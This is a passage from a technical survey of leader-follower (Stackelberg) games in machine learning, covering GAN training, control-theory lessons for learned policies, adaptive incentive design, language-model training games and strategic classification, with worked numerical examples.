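A common failure in GAN training is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. Metz and colleagues trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a ring. With standard training, the generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time. With ten unrolled discriminator steps, the generator soon spread over all eight.

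They then stacked three handwritten digits in each image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, and counted how many the generator could produce.

| Discriminator's size compared with the generator's | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Ten unrolled steps helped in both cases, but a single step did not help the larger discriminator. Doubling the discriminator's size without unrolling raised the count more than adding ten unrolled steps to the smaller one. Metz and colleagues considered none of their measures conclusive on its own but found the combined evidence compelling.

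Fiez and colleagues tested the total derivative. In their simplest test, they trained a GAN to learn the covariance matrix of random data with 2, 5 or 10 dimensions, using a learning rate of 0.01 for the leader and 0.04 for the follower. Leader-follower training reached the solution in fewer steps than simultaneous training, which cycled.

They next trained small networks, with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, on data from four or eight clusters. They ran each method ten times, for 60,000 batches per run. With four clusters, both methods produced a good generator and ended near points that looked like differential Stackelberg equilibria but not Nash equilibria. With eight clusters, simultaneous training cycled and did badly until the learning rates had fallen far enough, while leader-follower training quickly came close to the true distribution.

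Fiez and colleagues classified the end points by computing some of the smallest and largest eigenvalues, using H + ρI in place of H for the leader's second total derivative. "Nearly all" of the eigenvalues were positive at the four-cluster end points, which is good evidence, but not proof, that these points were close to an equilibrium.

A last test used a larger network and images of handwritten digits. It was meant to show that the method can handle millions of parameters, not that it produces better images than simultaneous training. Over ten runs, leader-follower training was stable and came close to the maximum score on a standard measure of image quality. In the 2019 version of this test, ρ was 5,000, which would have removed most of the leader's correction unless the discriminator's curvature was of a similar size.

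Fiez and Ratliff varied the ratio of learning rates on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, two standard collections of photographs. A faster discriminator improved the results, but the best ratio depended on the strength of the gradient penalty.

### When the follower has several best replies

The total derivative tracks one reply as it changes smoothly. If the follower has another reply that is just as good but far away, the leader's gradient contains no information about it. Jin and colleagues give the example

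f(u, v) = 0.2uv − cos v.

Suppose u must lie between −1 and 1, and v between −2π and 2π. At u = 0 the follower has two best replies, v = π and v = −π, and both give the leader a cost of 1. If the leader moves u away from 0, the follower can choose the v with the same sign as u, which raises the leader's cost, so u = 0 is the leader's best choice.

The true solution is not a resting point of the gradient method, because the leader's cost has a kink there. With the follower at π, the derivative is 0.2π, so the leader lowers u. If the follower adjusts only locally, u falls to −1, v moves to about 2.94 and the leader's cost appears to be 0.39. But the follower's true best reply is now about −3.34, which would raise the leader's cost to 1.65.

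If the follower can find a nearly best reply among all its options, the leader can take a gradient step against that reply. Jin and colleagues proved that in a smooth zero-sum game the leader then comes close to a stationary point of its worst-case cost, even if that cost has kinks. Their measure of the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, down to a level set by how inexact the replies are. Such replies are hard to find for a neural network, and computing a global solution is NP-hard in general.

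Ties are a bigger problem outside zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, all of the follower's tied replies give the leader the same cost, so the leader's worst-case cost can have a kink but not a jump. In other games, one tied reply may give the leader a cost of 1 and another a cost of 10, as in the first example of ties. A small change in u can then break the tie and make the leader's cost jump, and a gradient method cannot detect this jump from gradients at the current point.

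## Which lessons of control theory carry over to learned policies?

In the gradient methods described so far, each player chose a list of numbers and the follower replied to the leader's list. If those numbers are the parameters of a neural network that turns observations into actions, the leader is again choosing a rule, which machine-learning researchers call a policy. The follower replies to the whole policy, which is the situation that standard optimal control could not handle in the 1970s.

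### What the learning papers took from control theory

Fiez and colleagues wrote in 2019 that machine-learning researchers had mostly ignored games with an order of play, while control theorists had long studied them. They cite five control works: the textbook by Başar and Olsder, the 1979 paper by Başar and Selbuz on leaders with memory, the study of tie-breaking by Jungers and colleagues, and two papers by Papavassilopoulos and Cruz, one on nonclassical control problems and one on strategies with memory. They do not cite Simaan and Cruz, who introduced the feedback Stackelberg solution. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026), which trains two language models as leader and follower, cites Simaan and Cruz for the solution concept.

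Fiez and colleagues took their definition of a solution from this literature. When several replies are equally good for the follower, their leader plans for the one that is worst for the leader. They also quote the textbook's theorem that if the follower always has a single best reply, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium.

Their proofs use different tools. The implicit function theorem gives the follower's local reply, and the algebra of block matrices shows which resting points attract the players. To handle random gradients, the proofs use stochastic approximation, which compares noisy updates with a differential equation. They show that, near a stable equilibrium and with small enough learning rates, the follower's updates will with high probability stay close to the reply the leader expects.

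These proofs involve no state that changes over time and no information structure. Fiez and colleagues suggest that the updates could come from policy-gradient reinforcement learning, in which each player adjusts its policy's parameters to lower its own cost. Their theorems would then apply to these parameters but would not cover what the policy observes or which rules it can express.

### The best rule a policy can express

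The two-step river example shows how much these choices matter. The follower removes an amount v of the waste, leaving x₂ = 1 − v. The leader then removes u, leaving x₃ = x₂ − u. The leader's cost is x₃² + 2u² + 2v², and the follower's is x₃² + v². The figures below are calculated from these formulas, not taken from a published experiment.

Suppose the leader learns a single parameter p and removes u = px₂. The follower's best reply is v = (1 − p)²/(1 + (1 − p)²), so the leader's cost is

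[(1 − p)² + 2p² + 2(1 − p)⁴] / [1 + (1 − p)²]².

The cost is lowest at p ≈ 0.37, where it is about 0.505. A leader that descends the total derivative reaches this minimum. A leader that descends only the partial derivative treats v as fixed and stops at p = 1/3, because removing a third of the remaining waste is best once the follower has acted. Its cost is then 0.509, the same as for a leader that decides stage by stage.

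Neither leader reaches 0.5, the cost of the best affine rule, because that rule is not of the form px₂. A gradient method can solve the game only within the chosen class of policies.

| What the leader learns | End point with the partial derivative | Cost | End point with the total derivative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number u | u = 0.200 | 0.560 | u = 0.273 | 0.545 |
| u = px₂ | p = 0.333 | 0.509 | p = 0.370 | 0.505 |
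| u = α + w(x₂ − ¾) | depends on the start | at least 0.500 | α = 0.25, w = 0.5 | 0.500 |

For the affine policy, the partial derivatives are zero at the Nash equilibria described earlier, one for each slope. Training can stop at different equilibria depending on the starting parameters, even though both players have exact gradients.

In this example, letting the policy react to the state lowers the cost more than correcting the gradient does. If training uses many different starting amounts of waste, the leader needs the memory-based rule found earlier. A policy can learn that rule only if it receives x₁ as well as x₂. A single controller that observes the full state would gain nothing from also receiving x₁.

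Recent work still restricts the leader's policy in this way. *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies a leader with a very large number of followers. It assumes that the leader's feedback rule is linear in the leader's state and the followers' average state, then optimises the coefficients. As with Medanic's linear rules, the result is the best rule of that form, but a leader with memory might do better.

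### When linear policies are enough

Restricting players to linear rules can be harmless in zero-sum linear-quadratic games. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) studies players who use u = Kx and v = Lx over an infinite horizon and learn the matrices K and L. The paper relies on a result from robust control that if the game has a unique saddle point for every starting state, a pair of fixed linear rules attains it.

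At a saddle point, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The leader cannot gain from promises or threats either, because the follower can play its own saddle-point strategy and keep the leader's cost from falling below the saddle-point cost. The leader-follower solution therefore gives the same cost as the Nash equilibrium. In the river example, however, both players want less waste and disagree only about who should do the work, so the leader can gain by changing the follower's incentives.

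Bu and colleagues let the leader update with a natural gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient to suit the policy. The follower can use any method based on first derivatives. From any suitable starting point, the players converge to the Nash equilibrium at a sublinear rate, which becomes linear near the solution. If the leader instead uses a quasi-Newton update, which also takes curvature into account, convergence is quadratic, so each step near the solution roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Either player can lead, whereas an earlier algorithm required the player who maximises the cost to lead.

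A second lesson from control theory is that a low cost does not guarantee stability in a zero-sum game. With a single controller and a positive cost on every state, the cost goes to infinity as the policy approaches the point where the state would grow without limit, so a descent method with suitable steps stays among the stabilising policies. In a zero-sum game, the two players' terms have opposite signs and may cancel, so the cost can stay finite even when the system is unstable. Bu and colleagues therefore choose the updates so that the players' joint policy remains stabilising.

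Other experiments test whether a learning algorithm recovers a known solution. *Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Linear-Quadratic Stackelberg Differential Games in Regime-Switching Diffusion Models* (2026) tests its algorithm on a noisy game whose coefficients change at random times. Each update uses 50 data points taken 0.01 seconds apart. The neural networks that estimate the players' costs met the convergence criterion after 81 iterations, and the difference between the learned distribution and its target fell below 10⁻⁷. This is good evidence that the algorithm computes its target accurately, but a more flexible policy might give the leader a lower cost.

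### Parameters that make no difference

A more flexible policy brings a different problem. Give the leader in the river a third parameter, c, and let its rule be

u = ¼ + ½(x₂ − ¾) + c(x₂ − ¾)².

Write z for x₂ − ¾. The follower's cost is then

5/16 + z²[(5/4 − c) − cz + c²z²].

When c is less than 1, the bracket is positive for every z, so the follower still chooses z = 0, which means removing ¼. The leader's cost stays at exactly 0.5.

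A differential Stackelberg equilibrium requires the leader's second total derivative to be positive definite. With α and w as the only parameters, its eigenvalues at the optimum are about 7.9 and 0.65, so the condition holds. Including c adds a zero eigenvalue, and the condition fails. The leader then has a line of equally good parameters instead of one isolated solution, so local results that assume a strict equilibrium do not cover this case. Fiez and colleagues warned that equilibria may not be isolated when the Jacobian of the learning dynamics is singular.

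Gradient descent may still bring the cost down to 0.5. However, the theory no longer determines the final value of c, which depends on the starting parameters and the path of training. Two training runs can end with the same cost but produce leaders that behave differently after an accident, like the affine and curved rules compared earlier.

The flat direction also ends abruptly at c = 1, where the follower is indifferent between removing a quarter of a unit of waste and adding a quarter (the equations allow negative removals). The second choice would raise the leader's cost from 0.5 to 1.5. A gradient that follows only the first reply does not show this jump, because that reply remains a local optimum until c reaches 5/4.

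A small penalty on c² in the leader's cost would select c = 0. Noise in the river would also make the curvature matter, because the leader would act at many values of x₂. But noise also changes the best slope, so it does not simply select one of the rules that were optimal without it. Neural networks have another kind of flatness, since different parameters can produce exactly the same policy.

### What one path cannot reveal

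The same freedom makes it harder to learn a leader's policy from past behaviour. Suppose the river example is repeated many times at its best outcome, so the records always show x₂ = ¾ and u = ¼. Every rule in the next table fits these records perfectly.

| Learned rule | Follower's best reply | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|
| u = ¼ | 0.375 | 0.547 |
| u = x₂/3 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
| u = ¼ + ½(x₂ − ¾) | 0.250 | 0.500 |
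| u = 1 − x₂ | 0.400 | 0.680 |

More records of the same kind would not distinguish the rules, because the rules differ only in states that never occur. The data would have to include other values of x₂ or an explicit description of the leader's rule. If the follower knows the learned rule and responds to it, three of the four copies fail to reproduce the behaviour in the data.

To learn how the follower responds, a leader needs varied data too. In *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026), the leader sends an incentive signal to a follower that decides how a language-model agent uses resources. The learned model of the follower's policy takes the signal as an input, so it can predict different responses to different signals instead of an average one. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then optimises the leader against this model.

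That method models how the follower responds to the current signal in the current state, but not how it responds to the leader's whole policy. A leader trained against it could therefore learn which signal to send now, but could not gain by announcing how it would react to the follower's behaviour later.

### Why Bellman-style methods decide stage by stage

Many reinforcement-learning methods use the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow. Researchers extend these methods to Markov games, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and actions. Qᵢ(x, u, v) estimates player i's remaining cost if the players take actions u and v in state x and then continue with their current policies. An update solves a small leader-follower game in every state, with Q₁ and Q₂ as the costs, and uses the results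 to revise the estimates for earlier states.

In the river, only the leader acts at x₂, and its remaining cost there is

Q₁(x₂, u) = (x₂ − u)² + 2u².

The minimum is at u = x₂/3. The best affine rule, with slope ½, removes slightly less than this at x₂ = 0.7. Its benefit comes earlier, because the follower takes the slope into account when it chooses v. But v² is no longer part of the remaining cost at x₂, so the update cannot account for that benefit, even with more data or a larger network.

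These methods therefore compute the feedback Stackelberg solution, which is time-consistent by definition, as Lü and colleagues note. That makes it a sensible target when nobody can enforce the leader's promises, but the wrong one when the leader can commit to a policy.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) proves error bounds that hold after a finite number of updates, under a condition on the players' policies. Most earlier guarantees were asymptotic or local, or relied on restrictive assumptions. These bounds show how quickly the calculation converges, but they do not restore the leader's ability to commit to later actions.

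Some researchers make a Bellman-style method suitable for commitment by assuming that the follower is myopic, meaning it considers only its immediate cost. Its reply in a state then depends only on what the leader does in that state, so the leader can find its best rule by working backwards. But this assumption also removes most of the leader's influence. In the river example, a myopic follower would count its own effort v² and ignore the waste left at the end, so it would remove no waste, whatever rule the leader announced. The leader's lowest possible cost would rise from 0.5 to 0.667.

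### Solvers for vehicles

In traffic, usually nobody enforces one driver's promises to another, and every driver must react to unexpected events. Li, Sojoudi and colleagues (2024) therefore prefer the feedback solution to a fixed schedule for problems such as merging lanes, in *The computation of approximate feedback Stackelberg equilibria*. The feedback solution is hard to compute because the usual backward recursion needs a grid over all states and actions, and the grid quickly becomes too large.

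Their solver works near a single trajectory. It treats each player's decision as an optimisation problem with the other players' policies as constraints. It then uses Newton steps to solve the optimality conditions for all these nested problems, while a barrier keeps the players within limits such as the edge of the road. If the game is nonlinear, the solver repeatedly approximates it as a linear-quadratic game around the current trajectory.

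Li and colleagues tested this on two cars whose lanes merge, over 20 time steps. The first car, which acts first at every step, has the goal of reaching a certain lateral position and matching the other car's speed. The second car's goal is to keep its heading straight. Both must stay on the road and keep a safe distance. The solver converged to a local feedback solution from ten randomly varied starting states. In one case, a car left the road in the initial guess, and the solver corrected this by the sixth iteration.

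The experiment tests convergence but does not measure how much the first car gains from leading. The solver treats each policy as locally linear, because the exact calculation would require derivatives of ever higher order. After a disturbance, the computed policies are only approximately optimal. In general, a feedback solution may not exist, even with convex costs, because a jump in one player's policy can leave the previous player's cost without a minimum.

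An alternative that takes less computation is to compute an open-loop schedule, carry out its first step and then compute a new schedule. Li and colleagues give an example in which this produces a very different path from the feedback solution, even without disturbances. The difference is smaller in the river example. If the follower expects the leader to keep to its schedule but the leader recalculates, the leader's cost is 0.534, compared with 0.509 under the feedback solution, in which the follower correctly anticipates the leader's actions.

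*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a simpler controller. For each candidate action of the leading vehicle, it finds the follower's lowest-cost response, then chooses the action with the lowest resulting cost to the leader. An input to the controller determines which vehicle leads. If several responses are equally good for the follower, the controller assumes the follower will choose the one that is best for the leader. This optimistic assumption could underestimate the risk on a road, because another driver has no reason to break ties in the leader's favour.

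### Learning to commit to a policy

*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) studies leaders who commit to a whole policy in a Markov game. Its example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A leader can commit to tit-for-tat, which copies the follower's previous move and so gives the follower a reason to cooperate. Like the rules of Başar and Selbuz, tit-for-tat needs one step of memory, so a network can express it only if its input includes the follower's last move.

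Gerstgrasser and Parkes call any procedure that computes the followers' response to a policy an oracle. They show that the leader's best learned policy gives a Stackelberg equilibrium under two conditions:

- The oracle computes the followers' best response to each policy that the leader tries.
- The leader's reward measures how the policy performs against that response.

Some well-known methods do not meet these conditions. A 2022 system for designing tax policies fails the first because it does not train the followers long enough for them to adapt fully. A method for designing rules in repeated games fails the second because it counts the rewards the leader receives while the followers are still learning.

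The conditions describe what the leader should optimise, but they do not guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the optimum. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that learning can fail if the followers switch to their best response immediately after every change in the leader's policy. In the river example, learning goes wrong because a standard learner at x₂ compares the costs that follow different removals while treating x₂ as given. The follower has already responded to the leader's slope, but the learner does not connect its action at x₂ with that response. With the policy u = px₂, it moves towards p = 1/3, although the best value is 0.37.

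The remedy is to make the followers' adaptation part of the leader's learning problem. Suppose a follower learns about the leader's policy only by asking what the leader would do in particular situations, such as x₂ = 0.7 or x₂ = 0.8. Each answer counts as an action by the leader, and the follower's later behaviour depends on the answers. The leader can then receive credit for an answer that changes what the follower does, even if that situation never arises in the game.

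Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that this construction turns the leader's task into a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a single learner that cannot observe the whole state. Ordinary reinforcement-learning methods then apply, under their usual assumptions. The follower can be a learning algorithm too, because it only needs to observe how the leader acts in different situations.

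Training a new follower for every leader policy is slow. Gerstgrasser and Parkes therefore train one follower that takes information about the leader's policy as an input and can adapt quickly to a new policy. Their method needed far less experience than earlier methods on their benchmarks, and they also applied it to a game based on the Atari 2600 console. The follower must still respond well to policies it did not see in training, because the leader is optimising against its responses.

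Another approach updates both players gradually. Zeng, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games*, study one leader and an infinite population of identical followers. Their algorithm alternates between updating the leader, a representative follower and the population's distribution. They prove that it approaches a stationary point of the leader's problem and bound the error after a finite number of samples. In simulated economies, it learned faster and found better policies than the methods they compared it with.

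Their proof depends on "gradient alignment", meaning that one part of the leader's gradient approximates the whole well enough. If that part is the partial derivative, the river example does not meet the condition. At p = 1/3 the partial derivative is zero, but the total derivative is about −0.2. The difference comes from the follower's response, which the leader needs to know. The condition is more plausible where the leader's policy has a strong direct effect on its reward and the followers' response reinforces that effect or barely changes it.

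### Shaping a learner instead of waiting for its response

Opponent shaping also takes the other player's response into account, but over a shorter period. When the leader in the river example uses LOLA to anticipate one learning step of the follower, with the policy u = px₂ and a follower learning rate of 0.1, the players settle at p ≈ 0.349, where the leader's cost is about 0.506. This value of p lies between the 1/3 reached with the partial derivative and the 0.37 reached with the total derivative.

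Gerstgrasser and Parkes attribute the difference to the aims of the two approaches. Methods such as LOLA and its successor M-FOS are designed to predict and exploit the way an opponent learns, so they deliberately let it learn only a little between the shaping player's updates. A Stackelberg leader's policy is meant to still work after the followers have adapted as much as they can. The control theory of commitment therefore gives little guidance on opponent shaping, in which the shaping player may benefit from responses that the opponent would later abandon.

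### Language models as leaders and followers

Several recent papers use leader-follower games to train language models, though some describe an equilibrium that does not require a leader. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), the leader chooses instructions, and a group of language models answers them in duels judged by other models in the group. The leader uses EXP3, an algorithm that chooses options more often if they have worked well before. The followers learn either from pairs of better and worse answers or from scores that their peers give during training.

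The paper describes the end point as one where the leader cannot improve its choice of instructions given the followers' behaviour, and the followers cannot improve given the instructions. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium, and the Stackelberg solution of the duopoly does not meet it. To act as a Stackelberg leader, the algorithm would have to predict how a different mix of instructions would change the followers after training, which alternating updates alone do not do.

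*ReMA* (2025) has the same difficulty. Its high-level model plans how to solve a problem, and its low-level model carries out the plan. The paper says that the leader anticipates the follower's reaction, but it too defines a Stackelberg equilibrium as a point where neither agent can improve by changing only its own strategy. The two models may still work well together, but this definition doesn't establish that the high-level model benefits from leading.

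In the game of Formenti and colleagues, the follower actually moves after the leader. The game is meant to find errors in preference models, which developers use to train language models and which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The leader writes an answer to a prompt, and the follower sees both before writing an alternative. Several preference models then compare the two answers. The leader tries to minimize the variance of their predictions, and the follower tries to maximize it. The follower therefore looks for comparisons on which the models disagree, while the leader tries to write answers for which such comparisons are hard to find.

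Each player also pays a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Let V(x, y) be the follower's best attainable value after prompt x and answer y, including its penalty, and let τ be the weight on the leader's penalty. The leader's optimal policy is then

π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) e^(−V(x, y)/τ).

For instance, if the reference policy gives equal probability to two answers with values 0.10 and 0.02, and τ is 0.05, the leader chooses the second answer about 83 percent of the time.

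Formenti and colleagues prove that this solution is unique when both penalties are positive and the reference policies give every answer some probability. These conditions rule out the flat directions found in the river example, because the players may use any answer, so every part of a policy affects its objective, and the penalties count against any departure from the reference policy. In their algorithm, the follower learns faster than the leader. The algorithm converges at a linear rate when each policy is a table of probabilities, but the proof does not cover the neural version.

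In small experiments on prompts held out from training, the trained policies produced more disagreement among the preference models than the reference policies did. They also found more cases in which the models disagreed strongly and their average prediction reversed the true preference. The true preferences came from a synthetic judge, so the experiments did not test whether the method finds errors that people would recognise. A search for disagreement would also miss any errors the models share.

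The follower in this game responds to the answer the leader actually wrote and does not need to know the leader's policy. The follower's reply does not depend on what the leader would have written instead, so working backwards loses nothing. The leader moves first, as firm 1 did in the duopoly, but has no later action with which to reward or punish the follower.

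## What if the leader does not know the follower's aims, or the follower is still learning?

Simaan and Cruz remarked in 1973 that the leader-follower concept suits games in which one player does not know the other's cost function, or in which the players compute their strategies at different speeds. If the uninformed player has to lead, it can try to learn the follower's cost function from the follower's responses.

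Suppose the players repeat the two-step river game every year, and the leader starts with the affine rule of slope ½, which is right only if removing v costs the follower v². Write av² for the follower's cost of effort and p for the slope of the leader's rule. The follower's best reply satisfies av = (1 − p)x₃, so the leader can calculate

a = (1 − p)x₃/v.

If effort really costs the follower 2v², as in an earlier example, the leader observes v = 0.139 and x₃ = 0.556, which gives a = 2. The slope that makes the follower remove ¼ is 1 − a/2 = 0, so the next year the leader announces a fixed removal of ¼, and its cost returns to 0.5.

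### Estimating costs while adjusting incentives

Ratliff and Fiez (2018), in *Adaptive Incentive Design*, extend this idea to a planner with several followers, which they call agents. The planner knows that each agent's cost is a weighted sum of certain functions, but it does not know the weights. It has a target for the agents' choices and repeats four steps:

1. It announces incentives and observes what the agents choose.
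2. It writes down each agent's first-order condition. The marginal cost and the marginal incentive must add up to zero, and the planner knows the incentive, so this gives a linear equation in the unknown weights.
3. It adjusts its estimate of the weights by a small step that reduces the error in that equation.
4. It computes incentives that would make the target an equilibrium if the new estimate were correct.

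The method also works for agents that follow a simple learning rule instead of playing an equilibrium, if the planner knows the form of the rule. Without noise, the estimates converge exponentially, so the squared error shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. This requires persistence of excitation, a condition from adaptive control that the data keep providing information about every unknown weight. Ratliff and Fiez impose it on each round separately, while control theorists usually require it over a window of several rounds. If an agent chooses a single number, one round gives only one equation, so the per-round condition can hold only when the agent has one unknown weight.

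When there is noise, Ratliff and Fiez prove that the average squared prediction error falls to the variance of the noise, but not that the estimates reach the true weights. The agents may reach the target long before the estimates are accurate. In a simulated market, a regulator wanted two firms to charge prices of 5 and 7. The prices reached these targets almost immediately, but the estimates took much longer to come within 0.01 of the true values, partly because the prices provided little new information once they had settled. In further simulations, the regulator steered the prices successfully even when its model used the wrong functions.

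A small estimation error normally causes a small error in the response. Ratliff and Fiez prove that, if the estimated weights are close enough to the true ones, the game with incentives has an equilibrium whose distance from the target is at most a constant times the estimation error. But the game may have other equilibria too. In one example, two players each choose an angle, and each wants to be near zero but far from the other. The planner wants the angles to be −1.8 and 0.5 radians. Unrestricted incentives made this the only stable equilibrium. When the planner also penalised large incentives, a second stable equilibrium appeared at 1.4 and −0.9, with the first player almost opposite its target on the circle. Where the players start determines which equilibrium they reach.

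### Paying for information

The best incentive for steering a follower may reveal little about it. Suppose the leader in the river example announces a rule with slope 1, so the leader clears every extra unit of waste. The follower then removes nothing, whatever its cost of effort, and the leader learns nothing about a. To learn, the leader has to try a different slope, which may raise its own cost that year.

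Two recent methods balance this cost against the value of the information. In the method of Vasileiou and colleagues, the planner alternates between probing incentives, chosen to learn about the agents, and incentives that are best according to its current estimates. They show that, in a certain region, different incentives always lead to different responses, so the planner can learn without the usual excitation condition. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that the estimates converge to the true values even if probing becomes less frequent over time. The planner's average loss compared with a planner who knew the costs from the start then goes to zero. For example, a planner that probed only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would probe in 100 of the first 10,000 rounds, or 1 percent.

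If the leader only needs to find out which of a few known types of follower it faces, it can look for an incentive that makes the types behave differently. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies a leader who offers the same reward whatever the follower's type and observes only part of what the follower does. The leader weighs the cost of the reward against how much the resulting behaviour will reveal.

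### Changing incentives more slowly than the followers learn

The planner can also avoid estimating the whole cost function. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, base each follower's charge on its externality, which is the marginal effect of its action on the social cost minus the marginal effect on its own cost. If tᵢ is the charge per unit of follower i's action and eᵢ is its current externality, the planner repeats

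tᵢ ← (1 − β)tᵢ + βeᵢ.

Meanwhile, the followers can adjust their actions with any learning rule that would converge to a Nash equilibrium if the charges stayed fixed. When the charges stop changing, each follower's charge equals its externality, so its marginal cost including the charge equals the marginal social cost. The equilibrium is therefore socially optimal.

*Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022) applies the method to firms that choose quantities. In the duopoly with price 12 − q₁ − q₂, suppose the planner minimises an environmental cost of 2(q₁² + q₂²) minus the firms' profits. Firm 1's externality is 4q₁ + q₂. The planner's optimum is 1.5 units from each firm, and a charge of 7.5 per unit achieves this. If β = 0.1 and the firms reach equilibrium after every change, a charge that starts at zero reaches 7.16 after ten updates. If the planner and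 both firms instead moved all the way to their new values each round, the swings in the charge and quantities would grow by about 58 percent a round.

The planner therefore has to update the charges slowly, so Maheshwari and colleagues use the two-timescale learning rates described earlier. They assume that each set of charges leads to a unique equilibrium and that the social cost is strictly convex. Under further conditions, they prove global convergence for a class of quadratic games and local convergence for road tolls, but give no convergence rate.

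The planner needs to know the followers' current marginal costs, which may be private. For road tolls, it is enough to know the traffic on each road and how steeply travel time rises with traffic.

Maheshwari and colleagues show why the operator should not just follow the gradient of the total travel time. Suppose two roads connect the same places, and the travel time on each equals the share of drivers who use it. If the tolls are 2 and 0, all the drivers use the free road and the total time is 1, twice the minimum. A small change in either toll does not make any driver switch roads, so the gradient is zero and the operator leaves the tolls unchanged. Under the externality update, the toll on the empty road falls and the other rises. With β = 0.1, some drivers return to the empty road after four updates, and both tolls eventually settle at ½.

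Matt and colleagues point out that slow updates are a problem when conditions change quickly, because an adaptive incentive can counter disturbances only as fast as the leader revises it. Their fixed payment formula avoids this delay.

### Learning from responses alone

A leader who does not know even the followers' marginal costs can try a small change and measure its own cost after they have responded. Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games*, estimate the leader's total derivative by

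(d/δ)[J₁(u + δz) − J₁(u)]z,

where J₁ is the leader's cost after the response, d is the number of variables it controls, z is a random direction of length 1 and δ is the size of the trial change. The leader takes a small step against this estimate, then tries another random direction.

The leader must give the followers time to respond before it measures its cost. In the duopoly, suppose firm 1 estimates the total derivative of its profit at an output of 4 by raising its output to 4.2 and dividing the change in profit by 0.2. The true value is 2.

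| How far firm 2 has adjusted | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.00 | −0.20 |
| Halfway | 3.95 | 0.85 |
| Fully | 3.90 | 1.90 |

If firm 1 measures its profit too early, it concludes that it should produce less. Measurement error can also mislead it, especially when it changes its output only slightly. An error of 0.02 in the measured change in profit shifts the estimate by 0.1, but would shift it by 1 if firm 1 had changed its output by only 0.02.

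Maheshwari and colleagues assume that the followers have a single equilibrium response to each of the leader's choices, and that the leader's resulting cost is smooth. If the followers get close enough to equilibrium between measurements, the bound on the smallest expected squared gradient of the leader's cost over T rounds is proportional to d/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of variables. Ten times as many variables therefore require about a hundred times as many rounds for the same bound.

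The number of steps the followers need per measurement depends heavily on how fast they converge. With 50 variables and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 18 steps if each step halves the distance to equilibrium, but 250,000 if the squared distance shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of steps. Both figures leave out problem-specific constants.

Maheshwari and colleagues tested the method on tolls in a simulation of the Sioux Falls, South Dakota, road network. The planner could observe congestion but did not know how many people wanted to travel between each pair of places. In each of 12 runs, it updated the tolls 1,000 times, trying two toll settings per update, and drivers revised their routes three times for each setting. All the runs reached the same value of the planner's objective, which the researchers took as a sign that it might be the global optimum. This is weak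 evidence because every run started with tolls between 0 and 0.1. Each run used 6,000 route revisions, which would take more than 16 years if drivers revised their routes once a day.

Partial knowledge of the followers can make the problem easier. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) develops a method that uses the first derivatives of the players' costs but avoids the second derivatives and matrix inverses in the usual total derivative. *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower* (2023) studies games with one follower, where the leader does not know the follower's cost function or assume it has a particular form.

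### How learning speed can decide who leads

So far the leader has been the player who announces a strategy. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that when both sides keep learning, their relative speeds can determine who leads. Strategic classification studies people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a predictive model. For example, if a bank lends based on credit scores, applicants may open extra credit cards to raise theirs.

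If the bank changes its model rarely, applicants have time to adapt to each version. The bank can compare versions by their results after applicants adapt, so it is the leader. If the bank retrains its model much faster than applicants change their behaviour, it has already retrained by the time they see the results of each change they make. Applicants can then learn which behaviour leads to the model they like best, so they become the leaders.

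As in the duopoly example, a difference in speed is not enough. The slower player must also learn from the outcome after the faster player has reacted, for instance by comparing its profits at that point instead of following the partial derivative of its profit.

When the decision-maker is slow, Zrnic and colleagues have it estimate gradients from trial changes. If its cost after the agents respond is convex, its average excess cost over T rounds falls in proportion to √d/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The agents need only a fixed number of updates per round if they use gradient descent, start each round where they left off and have costs with enough curvature. When the decision-maker is fast, Zrnic and colleagues prove convergence but give no rate. Their proof requires the agents' average loss to approach that of their best fixed choice, given how the model reacts.

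### When following is better

A linear regression example from Zrnic and colleagues shows how both sides can gain if the agents lead. The agents can shift their features by a distance of up to B, and they want the highest possible prediction. The decision-maker wants accurate predictions. Suppose the true coefficient vector has length 1. If the agents shift by m in the direction that helps them most, the decision-maker's best reply is to divide the true coefficients by 1 + m². The agents' predictions then rise by

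m/(1 + m²),

and the decision-maker's loss from manipulation is m²/(2(1 + m²)).

If the decision-maker leads, the agents take the model as given and shift as far as they can, so m = B. If the agents lead, they take into account that more manipulation will make the model give less weight to the features. They stop at m = 1, where their gain is largest. With B = 2, the outcomes are:

| Who leads | Size of the shift | Agents' gain | Decision-maker's loss |
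|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agents | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

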